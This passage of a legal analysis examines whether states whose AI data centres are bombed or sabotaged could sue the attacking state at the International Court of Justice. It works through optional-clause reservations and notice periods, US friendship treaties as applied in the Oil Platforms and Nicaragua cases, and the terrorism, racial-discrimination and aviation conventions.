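| Hostilities, without similar acts | Nigeria, Romania | Blocks the case | Probably does not block it |
| Hostilities and similar acts | Hungary | Blocks the case | Might block it |
| Hostilities and national security | India, Pakistan | Blocks the case | Probably blocks it |
| Military activities and security measures | Greece | Blocks the case | Unclear |
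| Armed forces abroad | Germany, Latvia | Blocks the case | Probably does not block it |
| Commonwealth members | Britain, Canada, India | Blocks any case by a country it names | Same |
| Multilateral treaties | India, Pakistan | Blocks claims under the UN Charter, but not under custom | Same |
| Recent acceptances | Britain, Germany, Japan | Blocks the case for twelve months | Same |

### How an attacker can borrow the victim's reservation

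A struck state's own declaration can block its case, even if the attacker's declaration would allow it. Suppose Japanese forces destroyed a data centre in Mumbai. Japan's declaration has no exclusion for hostilities, but India's does. Because both countries accepted the Court's jurisdiction on condition of reciprocity, Japan could use India's exclusion as if it were its own, reading "Japan" wherever the text has "India". India's case would then fail because the dispute concerns hostilities in which Japan is involved.

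If Indian forces had hit a data centre in Osaka instead, Japan's case would fail as well, because India would rely on the same exclusion directly. India's reservation thus keeps it from being sued over its own strikes, but also from suing over strikes against it. Sweden has no military exclusion, and could sue Japan over a similar strike.

The Court applied reciprocity this way in 1957, when it let Norway rely on a French reservation to defeat France's case over Norwegian loans. The Völkerrechtsblog article notes that Germany faces the same difficulty. If foreign aircraft bombed a data centre in Frankfurt and Germany sued under the optional clause, the attacker could invoke Germany's own exclusion for armed forces abroad. Germany might do better under the European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes, because by 2024 it had not added its military exclusion to that treaty. However,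 the treaty only helps against other members.

A newcomer should also leave the twelve-month clause out of its own declaration, as Iceland did. If it copied the clause, even a respondent without one might invoke it to have the case dismissed as too early.

Reciprocity does not, however, let a state ignore its own notice period because another state could withdraw without notice. The United States argued otherwise to defend the change it had made to its declaration three days before Nicaragua sued. It said that Nicaragua could have withdrawn at once because its declaration had no fixed duration, and that the United States should have the same freedom towards Nicaragua despite having promised six months' notice.

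The International Court of Justice rejected this argument. Reciprocity concerns the "scope and substance" of what states have accepted, not the formalities for making, changing or ending a declaration. The Court compares the two declarations as they stand on the day of filing, so it does not matter that one state could have withdrawn more quickly before then. The judges also doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn at once. By analogy with the law of treaties, they thought a state whose declaration has no terms on withdrawal should give reasonable notice, and that three days was too short.

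A state can write this kind of reciprocity into its declaration. Spain's withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but against a state that can withdraw sooner, it takes effect after the same shorter period.

### The six-month warning

Britain, Latvia, Canada, Poland and Germany require a claimant to give them written notice "at least six months in advance" of suing. The notice must describe the claim and state that the claimant intends to go to the Court if the two sides cannot settle. Britain introduced the condition in February 2017. Latvia adopted it in 2019, Canada in 2023, Poland with effect from 10 January 2025 and Germany from 30 October 2025.

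The German government told the Bundestag that it wanted states to discuss their differences with Germany properly before going to court. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, traces the change to a case that Nicaragua brought over German support for Israel. Nicaragua reportedly sent Germany a diplomatic note on 2 February 2024 and sued four weeks later, on 1 March. Marquardt suspects that an "amicable settlement" would in practice mean political concessions to avoid a case.

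Penny objects mainly to combining the warning with a right to change a declaration at once. Suppose Canadian forces destroyed a data centre in Norway on 1 March. Norway writes to Canada on 2 March and may file from 2 September. Before then, Canada can write to the UN to exclude this dispute or end its acceptance altogether. If it does, Canada no longer consents by the time Norway may file. Penny concludes that Canada's acceptance is compulsory in name only, because Canada decides case by case whether anyone can sue it. He reaches the same conclusion about Britain, Latvia and Germany.

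Penny cites the legal scholar Mauro Barelli, who thinks a "courageous Court" might insist on some notice before a change to a declaration takes effect. But the duty to give reasonable notice seems to apply only where a declaration doesn't address notice, and in 2016 the Court confirmed that a state may reserve the right to withdraw immediately. Striking out the clause might not help the claimant either, because if the clause was essential to the state's consent, the whole declaration could become invalid too. Penny is probably right that the arrangement would survive a challenge, although a government would suffer politically each time it used it.

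The warning matters most after covert sabotage, because the government responsible may believe that nobody has identified it. It would learn from the victim's letter that it had been identified, and would then have six months to withdraw. A government that has openly bombed a data centre already knows that it may face a lawsuit, and can withdraw immediately without waiting for a letter.

Poland is the hard case for Penny's argument, because changes to its declaration take six months to come into effect. He infers that Poland cannot escape the court's jurisdiction once it has been warned, and he is right, but only just. If a struck state writes to Poland on 2 March, it may file from 2 September. If Poland withdraws its declaration on 9 March, its acceptance ends on 9 September, so the claimant has a week to file. Once the claimant files, the withdrawal no longer affects the case.

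Poland could block a case by withdrawing its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction before a victim gives the required six months' notice of its claim. Suppose Poland attacked on 1 March and sent its withdrawal to the UN the same day. Its acceptance would end on 1 September, but a victim that gave notice on 2 March could not file until 2 September. If Poland withdrew only after receiving the notice, the victim would still have time to file. Hungary's terms are more useful to a claimant in this respect. Hungary also needs six months to withdraw, but it does not require notice of a claim, so a victim would have the full six months to sue.

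Denmark, at the opposite extreme from Canada, has accepted the Court's jurisdiction for successive five-year periods since 10 December 1956 and can leave only by giving notice at least six months before a period ends. The Dutch Treaty Database records no notice before the deadline in June 2026, so Denmark should remain open to suit until December 2031.

A state that requires six months' notice before it can be sued probably has to give the same notice when it sues. Penny treats the condition as a limit on the substance of a state's consent, which an opponent may also invoke, and the British government has said it would hold itself to the same standard. So if Japan attacked a data centre in Canada, Canada would have to give Japan six months' notice before suing, and Japan could amend its declaration in the meantime.

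### What a struck state must say before it sues

Even when both declarations cover the subject, the Court can hear only a dispute that already exists when the claimant files. The Marshall Islands lost on this requirement after suing Britain in 2014 for failing to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. In September 2013, its foreign minister had urged all nuclear powers to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament. In February 2014, the Marshall Islands went further and told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations.

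Under the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Arms and Disarmament* (2016), a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the claimant opposed its position. Britain had not attended the conference in Mexico, and the claimant's statement there criticised every nuclear power without identifying anything Britain in particular had done. The lawsuit could not create the dispute, because Britain was entitled to a chance to respond before being sued. The judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote ended the case.

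One of the judges who would have let the case continue wrote, in an opinion published with the International Court of Justice's judgment, that it was the first case the Court or its predecessor had rejected outright on this ground. The judge also said that the law did not require awareness at all. The objection is reasonable, since Britain's opposition to the claim was obvious as soon as Britain appeared in court. But a claimant would be unwise to count on the judges changing their minds.

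An open missile strike should not raise this problem. The International Court of Justice explained that in an earlier case between Bosnia and Yugoslavia, the two sides' conduct during an ongoing war was enough to show that a dispute existed. The UAE would be unlikely to have to prove that Iran knew it objected to drones hitting its data centres.

After covert sabotage, the victim may blame only "a foreign power", as governments often do, either because it is unsure who was responsible or because a precise accusation would reveal how it found out. Such a statement resembles the one in Mexico and would probably not create a dispute with anyone. To create one, the victim has to name the state it suspects and describe what it believes that state did.

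If the accused state denies everything, its denial helps to prove that a dispute exists, because a dispute can be a disagreement about facts as well as law. Silence may also help to prove it if the accusation called for an answer. Under the optional clause, the victim does not have to negotiate or make a formal protest unless one of the declarations requires it. It could send a clear accusation, allow a short time for a reply and then file. The judgment does not specify how long the victim must wait, and each extra day gives an attacker with a right of immediate withdrawal another chance to withdraw its declaration.

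In principle, a claimant that loses because it said too little can make its accusation properly and sue again. Britain made a second suit much harder for the Marshall Islands. In February 2017, less than five months after the judgment, it added the six-month warning requirement and an exclusion for disputes about nuclear weapons, unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also join the case.

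## Commerce and friendship treaties

A state with a narrow declaration, or none, may still have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a trade treaty. The United States signed more than a dozen such treaties after the Second World War, usually called treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation. Most of their articles concern tariffs, shipping, taxes and the right to open a business, but one near the end is normally a compromissory clause, which refers disputes about the treaty to the ICJ. The United States, Israel and South Korea have no declaration in force, but treaties of this kind still bind all three.

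Under such a clause, the struck state has to argue that the bombing broke a promise about trade, not just that the attacker used force. Iran persuaded the Court to hear this argument after American warships destroyed Iranian oil platforms.

### When a bombing falls within a trade treaty

On 19 October 1987 and 18 April 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the US Navy attacked three offshore complexes that the National Iranian Oil Company ran as a business. Iran sued on 2 November 1992. Neither country had a declaration in force accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so Iran relied on a treaty of amity they had signed in 1955. Article XXI let either side take any dispute about the treaty's "interpretation or application" to the Court if diplomacy had not settled it.

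In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (1996), the United States objected that a "wholly commercial and consular" treaty had nothing to do with combat. The International Court of Justice rejected this by fourteen votes to two, finding that nothing in the treaty excluded the use of force from its jurisdiction. An act that violates a treaty right is unlawful whatever the means, so a state can breach a trade treaty through a missile strike as well as a customs order, and the same reasoning would apply to malware.

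Iran still had to connect the attacks to a particular article. The judges decide for themselves whether the alleged breaches would fall within the treaty's provisions, because the parties cannot settle jurisdiction by asserting or denying that the dispute concerns the treaty. Judge Higgins explained in a separate opinion that the judges should provisionally take the claimant's facts as true when applying this test. Iran named three articles, and only one met the test.

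Article I promised "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship". Iran argued that this made every unlawful use of force a breach of the treaty. The judges rejected that reading, which would have allowed general claims about force to reach the Court under any friendship treaty with similar words. They held that the treaty was about trade, investment and consuls, and that Article I set an aim which could help them interpret the other articles but could not be the sole basis for a case. The two governments' conduct supported this. The United States had not invoked Article I when it sued Iran over the embassy hostages, and Iran had not invoked the article when it sued over the airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988.

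Article IV required "fair and equitable treatment" of the other country's nationals and companies. The United States replied that this covered only Iranians who came to American territory. The judges rejected both that limit and Iran's reading. They held that the article concerns how a state treats foreign people and companies as they go about their business, and that it did not cover the attacks on the platforms. The Court did find a breach of Article IV in 2023, in a later case between the same countries. That case concerned American law that had let victims of terrorism collect from the assets of Iranian companies in the United States.

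Other paragraphs of Article IV protected property more specifically, but only within the territory of the state accused of harming it. A clause with that limit could help Japan if American officials wrecked a Japanese company's data centre in Texas, but not if they wrecked one in Osaka.

That left Article X, which guaranteed "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two territories. The United States argued that "commerce" meant only maritime trade and actual sales. The Court consulted legal and ordinary dictionaries and concluded that the word covers commercial activities in general, including "the ancillary activities integrally related to commerce". A state could therefore impede this freedom by destroying goods meant for export, or by disrupting their transport or storage. Undersea pipes carried oil from the platforms to an export terminal on Lavan Island. The judges could not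 yet tell whether the attacks had reduced Iran's exports, but at this stage it was enough that the destruction "was capable of having such an effect". By another vote of fourteen to two, with Judges Schwebel and Oda against, they accepted jurisdiction over Article X alone.

The requirement to try diplomacy first was easy to meet. When the United States later brought a counter-claim, Iran objected that the two states had not negotiated about it. The Court replied that it only had to find that diplomacy had not settled the dispute, regardless of who was to blame for the lack of talks. This is much less demanding than the conditions that defeated some of the DRC's claims against Rwanda, and a victim of sabotage would not have to give its attacker months of warning before suing.

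### The essential security clause

Friendship treaties usually allow measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests", and an attacker will rely on this clause. Unlike India's exclusion of hostilities, the clause does not prevent the court from hearing the case. In 1996 the International Court of Justice treated it as a defence on the merits, and the United States had by then accepted that its interpretation should be decided at that stage.

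The defence failed seven years later. In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to two that the clause did not justify the attacks. In the same paragraph of the ruling, and by the same vote, the court rejected Iran's claim that the attacks had breached Article X, so the vote does not show that fourteen judges supported each finding for the same reasons.

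According to the full judgment, reproduced by the case database WorldCourts, the judges considered the defence before asking whether the United States had breached the treaty. They did so because the original dispute was about the use of force, and neither government had mentioned the treaty at the time of the attacks. The judges then read the treaty's security clause together with the general law on force. An armed attack could be a "necessary" measure under the treaty only if it was lawful self-defence, so the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it first and that its response was both necessary and proportionate.

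The United States could not prove that Iran was responsible for the first attack. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal. The United States attributed the missile to Iran and struck the first platforms three days later. But it had recovered no fragments of the missile, and the judges found its satellite pictures of the alleged launch site unclear. The second American strike followed the mining of a US warship, the USS Samuel B. Roberts. The Court described whoever laid the mine as "an unidentified agency".

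The choice of target also weakened the American case. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. The judges said this did not suggest that attacking them had been seen as necessary. American forces had attacked one platform merely as a "target of opportunity". The April 1988 strikes were also part of a larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, in response to a mine that had damaged a ship without sinking it or killing anyone.

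A government that bombed a foreign data centre would face similar questions about whether it had told the other state that the servers were supporting attacks and asked it to stop, and whether the building was on its original list of targets. Showing that the site had some military use might not be enough. The United States argued that the platforms fell outside the treaty's protection because Iranian forces stationed on them took part in attacks on ships. The Court held that the evidence of a limited military presence did not make them military installations. The attacked state could argue the same about a commercial data centre with an army contract, but not about one that mostly served the army.

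Because the United States invoked the clause, the Court could judge its use of force in a case about trade. Judge Higgins voted with the majority but objected to the finding on force. She argued that courts do not usually put a finding about a defence in the formal decision, and that Iran had asked only whether Article X had been breached. Her objection is good, because a respondent that has breached nothing does not need a defence. A future attacker might therefore argue only about trade, since the United States won on that ground.

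### Why Iran lost on the facts of trade

Iran established most of its claim. The Court held that a state that destroys another's means of producing and transporting goods for export interferes, in principle, with freedom of commerce. This applied even though Iran's oil needed more processing before it could be safely exported. But Article X protected only commerce "between the territories" of Iran and the United States, and Iran could not show that the attacks had interrupted any such commerce.

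Iraqi raids had put the Reshadat and Resalat complexes out of action before the Americans attacked Reshadat in October 1987. Iran said that production was due to restart around 24 October, five days after the attack. The judges doubted this, because workers were still dismantling the turbines that powered the site. On 29 October President Reagan banned imports of Iranian crude. That left only a few days in which the platforms might have supplied American buyers, and Iran could not prove that they would have. When the Americans destroyed the Salman and Nasr complexes in April 1988, the ban had been in force for almost six months.

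Iran replied that its oil was still reaching the United States indirectly. It had sold more crude to refineries in Western Europe, and American companies had bought more fuel from those refineries, which the embargo allowed. The Court accepted that some of this fuel probably came from Iranian oil, but based its decision on who had traded with whom. Iran had sold oil to a European buyer, and a different seller had supplied the American customer. Iran had no financial interest in the oil after the first sale.

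The court applied the same rule when it rejected the American counter-claim over Iranian attacks on shipping, by fifteen votes to one. The United States listed ten incidents, but none involved a ship engaged in trade or navigation between the two countries. The Texaco Caribbean was carrying Iranian crude to Rotterdam when it struck a mine, and the Esso Freeport was sailing from Saudi Arabia to Louisiana. The United States also argued that Iran had made the whole Gulf unsafe for trade. The court required proof of an actual obstacle to commerce between Iran and the United States, and found that this commerce had continued until the embargo.

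Two judges thought that the majority had read Article X too narrowly. Simma, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, argued that the treaty also protected the possibility of future commerce, so the platforms did not lose protection while they were under repair. He and Elaraby, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Elaraby*, would both have counted the indirect trade. Simma is more convincing about repairs than about indirect trade. If a plant loses protection whenever it closes for maintenance, an attacker can avoid breaching the treaty by striking during a closure. But protecting indirect trade would make almost any attack on a large exporter a matter between that exporter and every country that eventually buys its products. For now, a claimant has to plan for the majority's view on both points.

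### How Nicaragua won under a similar treaty

Nicaragua had already succeeded with an almost identical clause in its case against the United States. Besides the optional clause, it relied on a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. It added the treaty only after filing the case, in its first full written pleading. The United States objected that this was too late and that Nicaragua had never mentioned the treaty in diplomatic talks. The International Court of Justice (1984) saw no point in making Nicaragua file a new application. A claimant may add a treaty later if this does not turn the dispute into a different one. The judges voted fourteen to two that the court had jurisdiction under the treaty.

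The American reservation about multilateral treaties kept the UN Charter out of the case, but it did not apply to a treaty between two states.

In 1986 the Court ruled on several claims under the treaty:

| Nicaragua's complaint | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| The United States mined its ports | Breach of freedom of commerce and navigation | 14–1 |
| The United States attacked its territory and imposed a trade embargo | Breach of the same article | 12–3 |
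| These attacks and the embargo defeated the treaty's object and purpose | Upheld | 12–3 |
| The Contra rebels killed, wounded and kidnapped Nicaraguans, contrary to "equitable treatment" | Failed, because the judges could not attribute those acts to the United States | None on this point alone |

The International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's claim covered physical damage to its ships and the resulting damage to its trade. The judgment does not examine which ships or cargoes were travelling to or from the United States. This may be because the United States had stopped taking part in the case and so did not raise the issue. Iran's claim later failed on that question in *Oil Platforms*, so a future claimant should not expect the court to leave it unexamined.

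A state that can rely only on a trade treaty could not repeat Nicaragua's claim that the treaty's object and purpose had been defeated. The judges said that the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose comes from customary law, and that the treaty's disputes clause would not have covered the claim. They could decide it only because Nicaragua could also rely on the optional clause.

The ruling on the embargo against Nicaragua is more useful. The United States imposed the embargo on 1 May 1985 and, on the same day, gave the one year's notice required to end the treaty. The Court held that the embargo breached the treaty, which remained in force during the notice period. Iran suggested in its own case that the American oil embargo was also unlawful, but it never made this a formal claim, so the judges considered only the embargo's practical effect, which defeated Iran's case. If the attacker's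 sanctions had already harmed a state's trade before the strike, that state should challenge the sanctions and the strike together.

The United States could not rely on the security clause against Nicaragua either. The treaty allowed measures that were "necessary", not measures that a party "considers necessary", so the judges could decide what was necessary. They held that the mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations could not possibly qualify. They also rejected the defence for the embargo of May 1985, because they had no evidence of how policies that Washington had been criticising for four years had become a threat at that point. Many newer trade agreements use the words "it considers necessary", which would give an attacker a much stronger defence. Disputes under these agreements also usually go to special panels rather than to the ICJ.

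### Which American treaties remain

The treaty with Iran ended in October 2019, a year after the United States gave notice, so Iran cannot invoke it over the 2026 strikes. The United States still has friendship treaties with several countries that matter to AI. The treaty with Japan took effect in October 1953 (Enforcement and Compliance, *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation*, 1953) and the one with South Korea in November 1957 (WIPO, *Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation*). The article numbers below are least certain for Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany.

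| Treaty partner | Signed | Disputes article | Essential security clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1953 | Article XXIV, naming the ICJ | Article XXI |
| South Korea | 1956 | Article XXIV, naming the ICJ | Article XXI |
| Israel | 1951 | Article XXIV, naming the ICJ | Article XXI |
| Denmark | 1951 | Article XXIV, naming the ICJ | Article XXI |
| Netherlands | 1956 | Article XXV, naming the ICJ | Article XXII |
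| Ireland | 1950 | Article XXIII, naming the ICJ | Article XX |
| Germany | 1954 | Article XXVII, probably arbitration unless both states choose the ICJ | Article XXIV |

These treaties give the partners a way to sue the United States that the optional clause does not. They also give the United States a way to sue its partners. If Israeli agents sabotaged a data centre in Virginia, for example, the United States could try to sue Israel under the 1951 treaty.

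The attacker also has less opportunity to escape the court's jurisdiction under a friendship treaty than Canada or Britain has under the optional clause. Friendship treaties generally require a year's notice to end, which gives the struck state time to file a case.

No treaty of this kind gives the ICJ jurisdiction between the United States and Russia or the People's Republic of China. The United States signed one with the Republic of China in 1946, but it now applies that treaty to Taiwan, which is not a party to the Court's Statute. The United States therefore has these treaties with its allies but not with its main rivals in AI.

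The United States and Oman signed the *Treaty of Amity, Economic Relations and Consular Rights* (1958) at Salalah. The State Department's *Treaties in Force 2006* (2006) dates its entry into force to 11 June 1960, and the treaty was still on the department's list in November 2007. Like the Iranian treaty, it belongs to a small group that opens with a promise of peace and friendship, but Oman could not bring a case to court on that promise alone. It would need a disputes clause naming the ICJ, which most but not all American treaties of the period had. The United States has no comparable treaty with the UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. A treaty with the UAE would not help the UAE sue Iran anyway, because only the UAE and the United States could use it against each other.

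### A data centre that sells across a border

Suppose American agents destroy a data centre near Seoul. The South Korean company that owns it rents out computing power and access to AI models, and a fifth of its customers are in the United States. South Korea can file a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice under the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation.

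Its lawyers should rely on Article XIX, which guarantees freedom of commerce between the two territories. The treaty's language about friendship would not be enough alone, and a claim of unfair treatment would probably fail, as Iran's did. The United States would then argue that "commerce" in a 1956 treaty means goods and ships, not computation.

The Court has never decided whether cloud services count as commerce under one of these treaties, but they probably do. In its 1996 judgment in *Oil Platforms*, the Court read the word broadly and quoted definitions that include transport and financial operations. In 2009, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it held that "commerce" in a treaty from 1858 could change in meaning over time and covered carrying tourists for payment. In 2023 it found that American measures against Iranian companies, including banks, had breached the freedom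 of commerce in the 1955 treaty. The best counter-argument is that the 1996 judgment refers to the destruction and storage of "goods". But that case was about oil, so the judges had no reason to discuss anything else. Since the attack was at least capable of interrupting sales to Americans, the case should survive preliminary objections.

South Korea would then have to prove that the strike interrupted commerce between its territory and that of the United States. This would depend more on who had contracts with whom than on the route the data took. If a company in California bought computing directly from the Korean operator, that would be commerce between the two territories, even if the data passed through Japan. If the operator sold its capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which then served the Californian company, that company's loss would probably not count, just as fuel from European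 refineries did not count for Iran.

American ownership complicates the question of whether there was trade between the two territories. Suppose the Seoul site belonged to the Korean subsidiary of an American cloud company, and customers in the United States paid the parent. South Korea could point to the payments between parent and subsidiary as trade between the territories. The United States would answer that the customers had bought from an American company at home. The oil cases don't settle which view is right, and a claimant would be safer if the subsidiary also sold directly to American customers.

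If the operator moved its customers' work to another site, as cloud companies often can within minutes, the United States might argue that the attack had impeded no commerce. In *Oil Platforms*, however, the Court looked at commerce "at that time and from that source", and did not ask whether buyers could find oil elsewhere. South Korea could argue that sales from this data centre stopped, even if the operator kept its customers. Its argument would be weaker if the site was only a backup that had served no American customer.

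The treaty is least useful for the attack that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss, the sabotage of a rival's training run. A data centre that is only training a model sells nothing yet, and the Court said harm to the potential for future commerce is not necessarily harm to freedom of commerce. South Korea could compare the half-trained model to oil that still needed processing, which would help if the developer already had American buyers for the model. But if the developer was years from selling the model, or meant to keep it for its own use, the claim would probably fail under the majority's approach, though perhaps not under Simma's.

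Sanctions could damage the claim just as much. A government that fears a foreign AI company enough to destroy its servers may first ban its own citizens from buying the company's services. If the United States had done that a month before the attack, there would be no direct trade left to protect, and South Korea would have to show that the ban itself breached the treaty. Even a ban imposed ten days after the attack might matter if the servers had been down for repairs, as it did in Iran's case. The operator therefore has reason to keep its contracts, invoices and usage records outside the data centre, because they may be the only proof that Americans were buying its services on the day of the strike.

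## Conventions on terrorism, aviation, nuclear sites and discrimination

Unlike the remaining American friendship treaties, the large multilateral conventions bind Russia, China and Iran, and many have a compromissory clause, which provides for disputes to go to the ICJ. But states wrote these conventions to deal with bombers, hijackers, nuclear thieves and the persecution of minorities, so a state whose data centre was struck has to show that the strike falls under one of those subjects. The terrorism conventions are also harder to use against a state because they concern crimes by individuals, and a state mainly breaches them by failing to prevent or punish those crimes.

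### Bombing an infrastructure facility

The closest fit is the Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997, which has 170 parties. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by unlawfully setting off an explosive in or against an "infrastructure facility" with intent to destroy much of it, where major economic loss is likely, even if nobody is hurt. The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombing* (1998) defines such a facility as a public or private one "providing or distributing services for the benefit of the public", and gives communications as an example.

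The AWS sites in the UAE fit this definition well, since people lost access to their banking apps when the drones hit. A laboratory that only trains models for its owner would be harder to fit in, because it does not yet serve the public. The weapon must also be an explosive or incendiary device, or one that spreads poison, disease or radiation. A petrol bomb qualifies, but malware that overheats servers probably does not, even if it causes a fire that destroys the building.

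Missile strikes fall outside the convention. Article 19 excludes what armed forces do during an armed conflict, where the laws of war apply. It also excludes the official activities of a state's "military forces" at other times, to the extent that other rules of international law govern them. The UN Charter governs peacetime air strikes, so they are excluded too. Cuba disagrees, and insists in a declaration reproduced in the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (1997) that the convention applies "with full rigour" when one state's forces attack another state outside an armed conflict. But Cuba has opted out of the court clause, so other states cannot use that clause to hold Cuba to this reading.

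It is less clear whether the exclusion protects intelligence officers. "Military forces" means armed forces that a state organises, trains and equips mainly for national defence or security, plus people supporting them under their "formal command, control and responsibility". Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, belong to the armed forces, but officers of a civilian agency such as the CIA meet the definition only if the agency has placed them under military command.

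Some governments have tried to widen the exclusion. Israel declared that "military forces" includes its police and security forces, and Germany declared the same about police. These declarations suggest that the term does not ordinarily cover police or security forces, although governments also make declarations out of caution. The United States declared that the convention does not apply to civilians who direct the official activities of military forces.

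The convention is easiest to apply to hired proxies. An attacker uses them to avoid a formal link, and without formal command they do not count as military forces. Suppose a GRU officer uses a messaging app to hire a petty criminal to burn down a data centre near Frankfurt. The arsonist commits an offence under the convention, even if the exclusion protects the officer. Germany would still have to show that Russia had broken the convention, and the best guide to that is a case about a similar treaty.

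### What Ukraine proved against Russia

Ukraine sued Russia at the ICJ on 16 January 2017 over events in Crimea and eastern Ukraine since 2014. Because no treaty let the court judge Russia's use of force, Ukraine relied on the 1999 Terrorism Financing Convention and the convention on racial discrimination.

In 2019 the ICJ held that the financing convention does not cover a state's own financing of terrorism (*Summary of the Judgment of 8 November 2019*, 2019). But "any person" can commit the offence, including a state official, and every party must take appropriate measures to prevent and suppress it. Russia could therefore breach the convention by failing to stop its officials from paying terrorists, but the payments themselves would not be a breach. In 2007, by contrast, the Court held that a state's duty to prevent genocide implies a duty not to commit it.

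Ukraine won very little when the case ended on 31 January 2024. It had accused Russia of arming and training groups in eastern Ukraine, and of supplying the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The judges held that "funds" means resources provided for their monetary value, which excludes weapons and training. *Ukraine v. Russian Federation* (Mälksoo, 2024) considers this reading key to the outcome. *Summary Notes* (Unnikrishnan, 2025) lists three judges as critics of the reading, along with the legal scholar Iryna Marchuk, who called it "disheartening". The critics have a good argument, because the convention defines funds as "assets of every kind". For now, though, a state that gives a saboteur a drone is not financing him under the convention.

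Ukraine won only one claim under the financing convention, based on three diplomatic notes it had sent Russia with detailed allegations about people raising money there. Almost a year later, Russia had failed to identify several of them. The ICJ's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024) reports that the judges found, by thirteen votes to two, that Russia had breached its duty to investigate. They rejected the other financing claims by ten votes to five. Several of these were too general, because Ukraine had not identified particular funds that Russia should have frozen or measures it should have taken to prevent the offences. The Court declared that Russia still had to investigate, but awarded Ukraine no compensation.

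The Terrorist Bombings Convention similarly requires a state to investigate when it learns that a suspect may be on its territory, and to extradite or prosecute a suspect it finds there. The state must also take "all practicable measures" against preparations on its territory for bombings. After the fire near Frankfurt, Germany should send Russia the organisers' names, phone numbers and travel records. If Russia did nothing, Germany would have a reasonable claim. Germany could also argue that Russia cannot have taken all practicable measures if its own officer arranged the arson. Nobody has tested that argument. The result of Ukraine's case suggests that Germany might win an order to investigate but no compensation for the servers.

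Ukraine also obtained a ruling on the 2022 invasion, although no treaty in the case covered it. In April 2017 the Court had issued provisional measures (binding interim orders), including one that barred both states from aggravating the dispute. In 2024 it held by ten votes to five that Russia had violated this order by recognising two breakaway "republics" and launching its "special military operation". Judge Abraham objected that the majority was arguably judging the legality of the operation, which was outside the Court's jurisdiction. His objection is strong, and different judges might accept it. Even so, a state that already has a case against a likely attacker should ask for such an order, because a later strike on its data centres might violate it.

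### Negotiation and arbitration before filing

Both terrorism conventions require a claimant to try negotiation and then request arbitration. If the states cannot agree within six months on how to organise the arbitration, either may go to the ICJ. The racial discrimination convention has no arbitration step. Under it, a state may take a dispute to the ICJ if the parties have not settled it "by negotiation or by the procedures expressly provided for" in the convention. Those procedures involve a complaint to the convention's committee.

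Georgia sued Russia on 12 August 2008, at the end of a five-day war, alleging that Russia was taking part in the expulsion of ethnic Georgians from South Ossetia and Abkhazia. The judges ordered provisional measures that October, but in April 2011 they found by ten votes to six that they had no jurisdiction because Georgia had not tried to negotiate first.

The Court held that Georgia and Russia had been in dispute about racial discrimination only since about 9 August. Georgia's earlier complaints had concerned other matters, such as the conduct of Russian peacekeepers. Between 9 and 12 August, Georgia's leaders publicly accused Russia of ethnic cleansing, and Russia denied it. This created a dispute, but Georgia had not proposed talks on the subject. The Court said that negotiation requires "a genuine attempt by one of the disputing parties to engage in discussions", and it repeated those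 words in Ukraine's case.

The rule is harsh on a country under bombardment, but a government can satisfy it by proposing talks in writing and allowing time for them. On 28 July 2014 Ukraine wrote to Russia to propose negotiations about the financing convention. Russia agreed, and the two sides exchanged notes and met four times in Minsk. Ukraine requested arbitration on 19 April 2016 and filed its case in January 2017, about two and a half years after its first letter. In 2019 the judges found that Ukraine had completed every step. They also ruled that a claimant under the racial discrimination convention may choose between negotiation and the committee.

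A struck state should therefore write to the attacker at once, identify the convention and articles it relies on, and offer dates for talks. If the attacker refuses to talk, the claimant can argue that negotiations are futile and move to the next step. Delay is less dangerous here than under the optional clause, where Canada or Britain could use a warning period to change its declaration. A state can opt out of the Terrorist Bombings Convention's court clause only when it signs or joins, and it must give a year's notice to leave the convention.

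### Drones and the aviation council

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, binds the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Iran and the UAE, and does not let them opt out of its disputes clause. Under Article 84, a disagreement that the parties cannot settle by negotiation goes to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. The Council is made up of 36 governments rather than judges, and either side may appeal its decision to the ICJ.

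Australia and the Netherlands used this route over MH17, which a Russian-made missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The attack killed 298 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). The two governments began proceedings in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council voted that Russia had breached Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. According to ICAO, this was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between members.

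Ukraine's claim over the same missile had failed in The Hague sixteen months earlier because supplying a weapon did not count as financing terrorism. Australia and the Netherlands could rely on an article that forbids states from doing what they accused Russia of doing, but no convention has a similar article for data centres.

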